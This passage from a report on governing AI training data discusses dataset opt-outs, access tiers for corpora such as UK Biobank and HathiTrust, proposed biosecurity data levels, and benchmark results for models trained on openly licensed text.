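Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site, is a similar case with text. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released it in 2020. EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a large public training corpus, and Meta used it to train the first version of its LLaMA model. The website that hosted Books3 took it down in August 2023 after a complaint from the Danish Rights Alliance. The takedown, which the Rights Alliance describes as removing the dataset, closed the main public source, but people had been downloading the books for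 almost three years, other copies remained in circulation, and models trained on the books were unaffected.

The Rights Alliance recognised the same difficulty when dealing with Common Crawl. C4, which Google made from a 2019 Common Crawl crawl, still contains pages collected then. In July and August 2024, while Common Crawl was agreeing to stop copying the Danish sites, people downloaded C4 almost 200,000 times from Hugging Face. According to PPC Land, developers have made more than 50 other training datasets from Common Crawl. A publisher who wants its articles out of all of them has to find each one and write to its maker.

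### The Stack's opt-out tool

BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, tried to make removal easier for programmers. Its dataset, The Stack, contains openly licensed code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. A programmer can type a GitHub username into a tool called "Am I in The Stack?" and see which of that user's projects the dataset includes. To opt out, the programmer submits a request from the same GitHub account, which shows BigCode that the request is genuine. BigCode then leaves the projects out of the next version.

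BigCode also tries to extend removals to downloaded copies by requiring anyone who downloads The Stack to agree to replace their copy with the newest version BigCode designates. A removal should therefore eventually reach every user who keeps the agreement. BigCode can't inspect users' computers, but the condition makes clear that an old copy is no longer acceptable. Common Crawl could add a similar term for domains in its registry with little effort, although it would need to know who its users were to enforce it.

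Few programmers have used the tool. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that BigCode excluded 1,561 projects belonging to 91 users and organisations, out of many millions. Perhaps most programmers who publish code under an open licence do not mind its use in training, but most have probably also never heard of The Stack. The tool depends on each person learning about the dataset and requesting removal, and it may miss code that someone else has copied into another project. A model trained before the request still contains whatever it learned from the code.

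### Apertus and old crawls

Swiss universities released Apertus, an open language model, in September 2025. Its developers excluded older pages from websites that now block AI crawlers, without requiring a removal request. They applied current robots.txt files to crawls going back to 2013, assuming that these websites would not want their older pages used either.

They ranked web domains by how much text each supplied to two filtered versions of Common Crawl, one in English and the other in many languages. They took the top million domains from each ranking and, in January 2025, downloaded the robots.txt file of every site they could still reach. If a file blocked AI crawlers from some of a site's pages, they removed those pages from all the crawls between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. Researchers have also measured whether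 the loss makes a model worse.

The method suits the dispute between Common Crawl and the publishers well. A developer can apply it to its own copy of the archive without rewriting WARC files, and a newspaper does not need to know that the developer exists. The method is also easy to repeat before the next training run, because anyone can download the current robots.txt files.

The block misses articles from a newspaper that closed in 2020, because the newspaper no longer has a robots.txt file. If a domain has changed hands, the new owner's rule decides whether the old owner's pages stay in. Sites outside the top million were not checked, and the block does not extend to copies of an article republished on other websites. The American publishers who joined Common Crawl's registry in 2026 would be covered only if they had already blocked AI crawlers by January 2025.

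During training, Apertus's developers also left a small share of the tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the parameters, which makes it harder for the model to memorise long passages word for word. They planned to publish a filter meant to stop the model from outputting certain personal data, and they advise users to download the latest version every six months. Filtering is much cheaper than retraining the model, but it offers no protection when a user runs the model without the filter.

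Hutiri and colleagues argue that an opt-out is ineffective once a model has been trained on the work, and that the problem gets worse when developers train new models on the output of old ones, because nobody can then trace the original authors. They propose checking each user's request against conditions set by rights holders. A musician, for example, might allow a model to draw on her songs for teaching but not for advertisements. This would give authors some control after training if the company running the model installed the check and recognised which works a request involved.

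### An example with one article

Suppose that in 2022 the Harbour Times, an invented newspaper, publishes an article about a ferry accident. Common Crawl collects the article once each in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its archive then holds three WARC records and three text extracts of the article.

In 2023 a university makes dataset A from the 2022 and 2023 crawls and keeps a copy of the article from each. In 2025 a company makes dataset B from all three crawls and keeps one copy after removing duplicates. There are now nine copies of the article's text, six in the archive and three in the datasets, not counting anyone's downloads. The company trains a model on dataset B. In 2026 the Harbour Times decides it wants the article removed.

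| Action in 2026 | What it reaches | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper blocks Common Crawl's crawler | Any later capture | All nine copies and the model |
| Common Crawl hides the article in its indexes | Searches for the article | All nine copies and the model |
| Common Crawl deletes its stored records | Six copies, and any new dataset made from the cleaned archive | Three copies in datasets A and B, earlier downloads, the model |
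| The university deletes the article from dataset A | Two copies | Seven copies, earlier downloads of A, the model |
| The company deletes the article from dataset B | One copy | Eight copies, earlier downloads of B, the model |
| Another developer applies current blocks to its training data, as Apertus did | That developer's next model | All nine copies and the existing model |
| The company retrains its model without the article | The model | All copies outside the company's new training data |

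To remove all nine copies, the newspaper would have to persuade Common Crawl, the university and the company, and it still could not find everyone who had downloaded the archive or the datasets. The company would also have to retrain the model to remove one article, which might cost millions of dollars. It could reasonably answer that a model trained on the article only once or twice is unlikely to be able to repeat it. That answer would be weaker if dozens of websites had carried the same report, since models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

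If the newspaper mainly wants to stay out of future models, it would gain more from developers respecting its current robots.txt than from a deletion by Common Crawl alone. Dataset B would still be available after that deletion, and a new developer could train on it without visiting Common Crawl. If dataset B still recorded which website each document came from, a developer could check those addresses against current robots.txt rules and drop the article.

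## Access tiers

A steward can rarely get back copies of a corpus once people have them, so its best chance to control the data is before release. The steward may choose different access tiers for different parts of one corpus.

| Access tier | What the steward can check | What it can enforce after release | What it costs researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Almost nothing; it may not know who has a copy | Its licence, if it can find whoever broke it | Storage and computing |
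| Download after accepting terms | A name or email address, which may be false | A contract with a user it can identify; it can close the account but not retrieve the copy | A few minutes, and limits on use |
| Approved users only | Identity, employer and purpose | It can suspend or sue the user, but copies stay outside its control | An application and a wait, sometimes of months |
| Secure computing environment | Identity and purpose, and also what users run and take away | It can stop a project at any time, but cannot recall results it has released | An application, limited software and computing power, and a review of results |
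| No access | Its own staff's use | Its staff's duty of confidence | They can neither use the data nor audit it |

Common Crawl offers open download. Harvard asked users of its scanned books for contact details, and LAION asks users of Re-LAION-5B for an affiliation. A dishonest user can easily invent either, but the steward still gets a list of honest users to contact when something changes. A contract binds only the person who accepted it, so if that person posts the data publicly, the steward usually has to rely on copyright or privacy law against others who download it. GPT-NL keeps its licensed news articles at the most restrictive tier and publishes only a description of them.

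### BigScience's network of hosts

BigScience was a year-long project in which more than 1,000 researchers from 60 countries built BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Its data governance group wanted people to keep some control over their text after model builders receive it. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) explains why existing repositories did not allow this. Where one organisation runs a repository, it alone decides how to share the data. On sites where anyone can upload a dataset, each uploader has to work out the law alone, often without legal expertise.

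Their plan relied on a chain of contracts. A data provider, such as a newspaper or an archive, would agree with a data host on what others could do with its text. The host would preferably be nearby, so that both worked under similar laws. The host would then sign an agreement with each team that wanted to train a model. This agreement would repeat the provider's restrictions and forbid the team from sharing the data. It could also require the team to fetch a fresh copy after a fixed period, so that deleted text would drop out of use.

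A new Data Stewardship Organization would bring together hosts, providers, model builders and advocates for the people described in the data. It would offer a standard licence to providers without lawyers and sort other licences into types, but it would not sign the contracts itself. A host that combined text from 50 providers could otherwise face 50 incompatible sets of conditions.

BigScience carried out only part of this. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper on the model, presents the international network as a long-term design, separate from the rules for the data BigScience used. BLOOM's training corpus, ROOTS, had 498 components. BigScience made 223 of them, or 45%, available on Hugging Face after considering their licences, the privacy risks and its agreements with the original custodians. It also put tools online for exploring the whole corpus.

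The project therefore sorted its data by what it could responsibly share, and its promises to custodians had some effect. But it published the result on a single platform rather than through hosts in many countries, as Jernite and colleagues had proposed. The 45% figure also gives some idea of how much such promises restrict other researchers, since nobody outside the project can rebuild the full corpus from the published components.

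### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading phrases in te reo Māori, the Māori language. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and supplied over 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku Media used its data to build a speech recogniser that is 92% accurate for te reo Māori and 82% accurate for mixed Māori and English speech, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

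"Kaitiakitanga" means guardianship. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for its pronunciation app, Rongo, makes the organisation the guardian of the recordings that users share, rather than their owner. Te Hiku Media may use the recordings to improve its own models, but only for purposes that fit Māori protocols and help to revive the language. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, adds that the work should build Māori skills and that the benefits should return to the community that supplied the data.

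Te Hiku Media also lets outside developers send audio to its speech tools over the internet. According to Science (2024), the licence for this service prohibits surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori corpora. Without the ban on building corpora, a company could run thousands of hours of Māori broadcasts through the recogniser and keep the transcripts as a free training corpus. Te Hiku Media can enforce this ban more easily than most stewards because it runs the service and can cut off developers who violate the licence.

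Large technology companies could use an open Māori corpus to sell the language back to its small community of speakers. Te Hiku Media warns that by simply opening its tools and data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Its restrictive licence probably helped persuade people to record their voices, although the campaign had no comparison group and the support of respected elders may have mattered more. If the licence did help, restricting access increased the supply of data, because a crawler could not have collected the campaign's 300 hours of recordings.

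Controlling access also costs money. A New Zealand researcher, Keegan, decided not to release a synthetic Māori voice publicly and is discussing its guardianship with three tribes. A local company donated a year of hosting and computing, but someone will have to pay after that. With a public release, each user would have had to run the model themselves.

### Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla Data Collective extends this kind of control to people who cannot run their own service. The Mozilla Foundation launched it in November 2025 with more than 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages, recorded by over a million people, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). The catalogue entry *Mozilla Data Collective* reports more than 470 datasets on the Collective's home page on 3 April 2026. It also notes that the Collective publishes no stable count of its providers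 or transactions, so it is hard to tell how much developers use it. The Collective became a separate organisation based in the United Kingdom in May 2026 (Mozilla Foundation, 2026).

Contributors keep their rights and choose the terms. They can use a standard open licence or write their own, and limit a dataset to certain users or purposes. Mozilla Data Collective says they can manage it alone, as a cooperative or through a trust. Developers have to open an account and accept a binding contract. Since the May update, a contributor can also require approval of each request. For a small language group, this could mean checking the credentials of people from unfamiliar companies.

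Contributors may charge a fee and keep all of it, while the developer pays the platform an additional 5% of that fee. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the system for setting prices and paying contributors was still to come, so it was not yet clear whether developers would pay.

A steward can add conditions to data that is already in circulation, as Mozilla did with its speech collection, Common Voice. Since October 2025, developers have had to get it through the Collective, which requires an account. The new terms cannot bind someone who already had a copy and never opened an account, so they will matter most for new recordings.

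### UK Biobank's approved users

UK Biobank holds health records, scans and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers. Researchers must apply for access and sign an agreement not to redistribute the data. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that the scheme has served more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries and led to over 18,000 papers.

In April 2026, sellers offered UK Biobank volunteers' data in three listings on a website owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Accredited organisations, not hackers, had downloaded the data, according to Xtalks' *500,000 UK Biobank Records Leaked and Listed for Sale on Alibaba* (2026). The Next Web reports that three institutions had broken their agreements. The British government said that nobody had bought the data and that it did not include names or addresses.

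Careless users caused more frequent problems. Researchers repeatedly posted partial or complete datasets on GitHub by accident, often while sharing code. UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. The number of breaches could be lower, because one exposed dataset can lead to several notices, or higher, because a steward never learns of copies that people pass on privately.

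The approval process was still useful because UK Biobank had agreements with named institutions and could trace the data to three of them. Common Crawl could not do this with an anonymous download. UK Biobank then paused access for everyone while its board investigated, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). Thousands of researchers who had kept their agreements temporarily lost access because of three institutions' conduct. UK Biobank also tightened its limits on exporting files, which brings it closer to a secure environment.

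The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of copies. Suppose each approved institution has a 0.1% chance of leaking its copy in any year, independently of the others. With n institutions, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 institutions and 63% for 1,000. Over five years, those figures rise to 39% and 99%. Better vetting lowers each institution's chance of a leak, but a steward that approves ten times as many institutions has to cut that chance to about a tenth to keep the total risk the same.

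A leak does more damage if the steward wanted to keep the data secret than if it mainly wanted to set conditions on its use. A company that found Te Hiku Media's recordings on a file-sharing site would still have no permission to use them, and a large company with a legal department might leave them alone.

### Computation without download

A secure environment, which health researchers call a trusted research environment, lets people use data without receiving a copy. Users run their code where the data is held and take away only results that the steward has checked. Services in England, Wales and the United States work this way with health records.

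HathiTrust, the shared digital library, lets researchers run programs on books inside a virtual machine, called a capsule, but not take the books out. A researcher creates a capsule and imports the texts to study. Staff review the results before release, as HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Environment* explains. A historian could leave with, for example, a table of how often novelists mentioned railways.

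Because readers never receive the books, HathiTrust can include works that are still in copyright. HathiTrust (2018) announced that researchers could analyse its complete collection of 16.7 million items in this way, not just the works out of copyright as before. That is about 17 times as many as the books Harvard released for download. A stricter tier therefore provides more data for researchers who need recent books.

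Training a language model in such an environment is much harder. A model can memorise passages of its training text, so a reviewer cannot treat its parameters like an ordinary result such as a table of word counts, which reveals almost nothing of the original text. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose forbidding users to take away the parameters of models trained on highly hazardous data. They acknowledge that existing secure environments have not handled large-scale AI training, which might need special computing clusters or a partnership with a large cloud company. For now, these environments are better suited to studying a corpus than to pretraining a model on it.

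### Grading pathogen data by risk

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five tiers for data about viruses, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what a biological AI model could learn from the data. They fear that such models could help someone design a virus more dangerous than any found in nature. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on such data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering.

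| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Registered users, with logs of what they download |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, choose hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users whose identity the steward has verified |
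| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a specific purpose, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Users who have passed prior screening, in a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

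An independent Pathogen Data Board would write precise rules for each level. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with public grants, and would apply only to new data, since older data is already widely available.

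The proposal assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous property to learn it. Some evidence supports this. Developers left viral data out of two biological models, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. However, the effect of filtering may not last, because someone can later train the model on the missing data. AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) also reports this weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that it makes controlling the data itself more important. If outsiders could not get the most hazardous data, developers could release models openly with less worry.

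Restricting BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would achieve much less if models could work out a virus's dangerous properties from gene sequences, most of which are already public. Several models predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that these levels restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues, who assume that models need such measurements to learn dangerous properties, say they would have to revise the levels if that proved wrong.

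BDL-1 also seems broader than the narrow restrictions they promise. It could cover new sequences from potato viruses as well as human ones. The controls at that level are light, but they would affect many scientists whose work has nothing to do with pandemics.

### Open-science objections

Some scientists fear that the levels would slow research when it is most urgent. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, applies the levels to data from early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, others were measuring how its spike protein attached to human cells, and vaccine makers used the results to choose their designs. Much of that data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

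Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. The essay argues that in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the outbreak would become, so an expert panel would have had to decide before it had the evidence. This is a strong objection to an exception that a committee must approve. An automatic rule might work better, such as leaving data on any newly discovered human virus open unless the board votes to restrict it. However, the most dangerous new data might then be public before anyone had reviewed it.

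At a 2025 workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argued that science should be open by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Nick Sofroniew, whose company had removed viral sequences from one of its models, acknowledged that this made the model less useful for developing vaccines and other treatments. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) adds that poorly designed safeguards could most harm researchers with few resources, who rely on open software to study disease.

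Scientists also disagree about how urgent the danger is. Producing and testing a virus in a laboratory remains difficult, and there is little good data linking a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. A sceptic can conclude that restrictions are premature, while supporters can answer that a steward has to act before that evidence exists, because it cannot recall data once it is released. The supporters' argument seems stronger for BDL-4, where there is little data and a mistake could be catastrophic, and much weaker for BDL-1, where the data is plentiful and already public.

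Sharing data with conditions can speed up science. *Community-led standards for global wastewater-based infectious disease surveillance* warns that if fully open release is the only way to share data, scientists may hold it back until they have published their own analysis. Databases such as GISAID and Pathoplexus restrict how others use virus genomes but have still enabled broad sharing.

No American rule yet resembles the proposed levels. In August 2026, the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* described federal policy on the biological risks of AI models as at best a patchwork. Even a good national law would have gaps, because a laboratory abroad could publish similar data openly.

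### Delays and unequal access

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already controls access to human genetic data to protect privacy. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, its committees can take months to consider a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at blocking disfavoured research. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Because of these problems, they want deadlines and appeals in their own scheme. They do not give an average waiting time or a refusal rate, so it is unclear how common long delays are.

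Approval can also favour researchers at particular institutions. HathiTrust lets any researcher create a demonstration capsule, but only people affiliated with its member institutions can request the full collection, and staff review each request, according to HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Data Capsule Tutorials*. The center's *HTRC Policies* bar accounts with Gmail and similar addresses, which is an easy way to check for an institution but shuts out independent scholars who have no other address. Approval can be broader, as UK Biobank's users in 60 countries show, but each additional institution with a copy adds to the risk of a leak.

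A secure environment shifts costs from users to the steward. With open download, the steward pays little, and each user needs enough storage and computing power. With a secure environment, the steward has to provide the computers, vet the users and check their results. If the steward charges fees to recover these costs, small laboratories may be unable to afford access. If a government pays, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for building the pathogen platform, a small laboratory could have access to better equipment than it has now.

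### Outside audits

Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Google did not release C4, its filtered version of Common Crawl, for almost two years. Other researchers could study its contents only after the Allen Institute for AI rebuilt and published the dataset.

An auditor does not always need a copy of the dataset. In a secure environment, an auditor could search it for personal data and publish only the totals. BigScience's tools for exploring ROOTS let people examine text that the project could not distribute. However, auditors using such tools can investigate only the questions the makers allowed for, and the steward can see what they are looking for.

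The choice of auditor matters more than the technology. A steward that approves every user can turn away its critics, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether its reasons are good. An independent body could decide which auditors to admit, much as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for appeals. The steward could still forbid anyone to take the data away, but could not choose who inspected it.

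## How well models train on openly licensed corpora

A steward that admits only openly licensed text needs few access controls, but its corpus is smaller and less varied because most web pages carry no licence. Models trained on openly licensed text do about as well as models from 2023 and 2024 that had the same amount of training on ordinary web text. They do worse than models trained on the best-filtered web datasets, mainly on questions about everyday life.

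### What the Common Pile contains

In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, about 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accept a text if it is out of copyright or if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They avoid text written by language models because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

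Kandpal and colleagues accept share-alike licences, which van Oort and colleagues exclude from the GPT-NL corpus. Wikipedia, its sister sites and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange all use these licences. Together, these sites supplied about 22% of the tokens in Kandpal and colleagues' training mixture, which the stricter rule would have excluded.

Filtering reduced the 8 terabytes to 1.8, mainly by discarding computer code. Patents made up 36% of what remained, but they are repetitive and don't read like ordinary prose. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source to see which ones helped, and cut patents to 4% of the training tokens. They used many of the better sources six times each. Scientific papers from one collection made up 27% of the tokens, and news sites 0.04%.

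### The Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma 1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma 2T on 2 trillion. They compared each with models that had similar size and training but used unlicensed text.

The table shows five of their 11 tests. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions. HellaSwag questions are about how an everyday scene is likely to continue, and PIQA questions are about practical physical tasks. In HumanEval, a model has ten attempts to write a short program that works.

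| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 42.4 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 34.8 | 44.5 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |
| MPT 7B | 1 trillion | 30.2 | 46.5 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 49.8 | 45.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 |
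| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 48.5 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 48.5 | 49.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 77.0 | 57.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 71.3 |

Comma 1T has the highest average score of the models trained on 1 trillion tokens, but only because of its programming scores. Without the two programming tests, it averages 58.9 and LLaMA averages 59.9. Comma 1T scores about 8 points higher than LLaMA on both MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but almost 14 points lower on HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research that links HellaSwag scores to training on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sport, of which the Common Pile has little.

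Comma 2T was trained twice on the same mixture, so some texts appeared as many as 16 times during training. Kandpal and colleagues think a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would work better. The models it was compared with, apart from Qwen3, date from 2023 and 2024, and web datasets have improved since then.

### Identical models, different data

A fairer comparison changes only the data. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on several datasets, for 28 billion tokens each. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with 300 billion tokens, and they have since extended it to additional openly licensed datasets. The two studies used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

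| Training data | Kind of text | Average after 28 billion tokens | Average after 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Filtered web pages | 43.7 | – |
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages with educational content | – | 57 |
| MixtureVitae | Mostly permissive text, with many worked exercises | – | 56 |
| Common Pile (Comma mixture) | Openly licensed | 40.8 | 50 |
| Common Corpus | Openly licensed | 37.6 | 47 (English part only) |
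| KL3M | Mostly government documents | 36.2 | – |

The Comma mixture trails FineWeb by about 3 points and FineWeb-Edu by 7. Most of the 3-point gap comes from HellaSwag, PIQA and a third common-sense test. These gaps are the best estimates of how much the licence rule lowers scores, but only for small models. On MMLU, most of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so that test is of little use for comparing the datasets.

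*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) almost closes the gap. It combines 211 billion tokens of permissively licensed text, government web pages, and exercises, many written by models, in maths, programming and following instructions. A model trained on this mixture solved 53% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, compared with 6% for a model trained on the Comma mixture. In a shorter experiment, leaving out the exercises reduced the score from 47% to 3%.

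Part of this advantage comes from training on exercises that resemble the test. These include GSM8K's own training questions, although removing the overlapping test questions did not change the result. Some of the same researchers worked on both MixtureVitae and the comparison in the table, but Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that MixtureVitae catches up with FineWeb-Edu almost entirely because of two tests that reward this kind of exercise. On the other nine, it trails 59 to 64.

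MixtureVitae also has a looser licence rule than the Common Pile. It includes government pages without an explicit licence, on the argument that using them is fair, and other pages that contain a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA". A steward with a strict rule could still add exercises if people wrote them or if the steward accepted synthetic text.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 170 billion tokens of the Common Pile. It beat the other open models of its size in the comparison but trailed both the Comma models and models trained on legally riskier text. TinyComma is smaller than Comma, and models larger than Comma trained only on openly licensed text would be more informative.

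### Common Corpus and German Commons

Pleias's Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens, divided into government, culture, science, web, code and facts from Wikidata (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). Nine languages have at least 10 billion tokens each, whereas the Common Pile concentrates on English. The culture collection consists of out-of-copyright books and periodicals, many of them badly scanned. Pleias built a model to correct the scanning errors, but it may rewrite the text on the most damaged pages.

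Langlais and colleagues trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on roughly 5 trillion tokens, counting repeats. It scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, about the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9%. On two common-sense tests, where the task is to choose the more sensible of two continuations and guessing would score 50%, it scored 52.6% and 54.1%, while Gemma scored about 59% on both. Langlais and colleagues call their models comparable to others of their size, which is true for grammar but overstates their performance on common sense.

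Most of the openly licensed text in *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) is old. The corpus contains 154.56 billion tokens from 41 sources. News accounts for 47%, nearly all of it from historical newspaper archives. Wikinews, the only other news source, supplies about 10 million tokens. Another 35% is cultural material, mostly old literature, and scientific writing makes up only 0.5%. A model trained on this corpus alone would learn far more about the German Empire than about present-day Germany.

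### Errors in licence labels

All these corpora depend on licence labels that may be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone who doesn't own a work republishes it under an open licence. A dataset's licence can also mislead. FineWeb's licence, for example, covers the collection but not the pages in it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes nearly all the pretraining data for its model, Soofi S, as "openly available". Much of that data comes from filtered web crawls, which anyone can download, but most of the people who wrote the pages gave no permission.

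The three corpora check their labels differently:

- For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They searched 52 Common Crawl crawls for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.
- For Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues relied on heritage institutions for many old works and applied their own rules, based on dates and authors' lifetimes, to the rest. For most scientific papers they took the licence from OpenAlex, a catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues rejected as inaccurate.
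- For German Commons, Gienapp and colleagues accepted the labels of libraries, universities, government agencies and other established providers without auditing them. They acknowledge that some labels may be wrong.

Openly licensed corpora differ in which video transcripts they accept. Pleias collected transcripts of about 2 million YouTube videos that carried an open licence. Kandpal and colleagues rejected that collection and made their own from about 2,000 hand-picked channels, containing 1.1 million videos. German Commons uses the Pleias transcripts for 9% of its tokens.

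Stricter rules can remove a lot of text. Gienapp and colleagues kept 70 billion of the 112 billion German tokens in Common Corpus after applying stricter rules on licences and quality. Even a careful check can miss copyrighted material, such as a book quoted in a public domain report, and can go out of date when owners change their licences. Mislabelled text can also lead researchers to underestimate how much performance a model loses by training only on openly licensed text, because the model may benefit from copyrighted work that the steward meant to exclude.

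### What website opt-outs cost

A steward could choose a weaker rule and exclude only websites that object. Apertus's developers did this by applying current robots.txt files to old crawls. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how this approach affects model performance. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, with and without documents from sites that blocked AI crawlers.

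| Training data | Average of 10 general tests |
|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5 |
| Without sites that had opted out | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | 42.6 |

The small gain from removing text is probably due to chance. It comes from a single test, and the model trained on the full dataset scored 0.3 points higher on the other nine. In separate tests of factual knowledge, the model trained without the objecting sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims designed to mislead it.

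Excluding medical sites that had opted out also reduced a model's medical knowledge. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without any opted-out sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the medical ones. Including the medical sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on another set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back the news sites that had opted out made no consistent difference.

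News was probably easy to replace because other websites republish it. About 0.35% of documents in the full dataset shared a passage of at least 50 tokens with a New York Times article, and 0.27% still did after the filtering. The experiment therefore measures how much performance is lost by respecting robots.txt, not how much would be lost if the newspapers' work were removed entirely. Fan and colleagues caution that small models memorise less, so larger ones might lose more.

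### Copyrighted books and newspapers in Norway

Newspapers seem to matter more for a smaller language. Norway's government asked the National Library to measure the value of copyrighted text so that it could design a payment scheme for authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports on the resulting project, Mímir, which trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each.

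Mímir's base dataset had 40 billion words, including web pages, government reports and old books. The extended dataset had 82 billion words. It added books and newspapers controlled by publishers, along with more foreign-language text to keep the languages in proportion. The researchers trained one model from scratch on each dataset, using about 256 billion tokens each time, and tested both models on 28 Norwegian tasks. They also trained the base model further on particular kinds of publishers' text.

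| Text added | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| All the publishers' books and newspapers | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Only the first row compares models with equal training. The models in the other rows were trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model, which may explain some of their gains. Training on fiction lowered the overall score but made the model's writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues want better tests of creative writing before anyone rules out fiction as useful training data.

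The researchers also trained models on both datasets starting from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained mainly on English. In these models, the publishers' text made little if any difference. Mistral's earlier training may have been enough, or its undisclosed training data may have included similar copyrighted text. In the second case, a steward that starts from such a model still benefits from copyrighted work, even though the steward's own corpus contains none.

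Some rights holders objected once they saw the results, so the library left about a billion words of newspapers out of the training data for the models it released. These models performed as well as the originals. Norwegian newspapers thus seem valuable as a whole, but any one publisher's share may be replaceable, which would weaken that publisher's position in price negotiations.

### The gap to leading models

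Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, averages 71.3 on the tests where Comma 2T averages 57.4. Comma 2T trails the leading models of late 2026 by much more. Licensing explains only part of these gaps. Qwen3 8B trained on 18 times as many tokens as Comma 2T, and the leading models also benefit from greater size and extensive posttraining.

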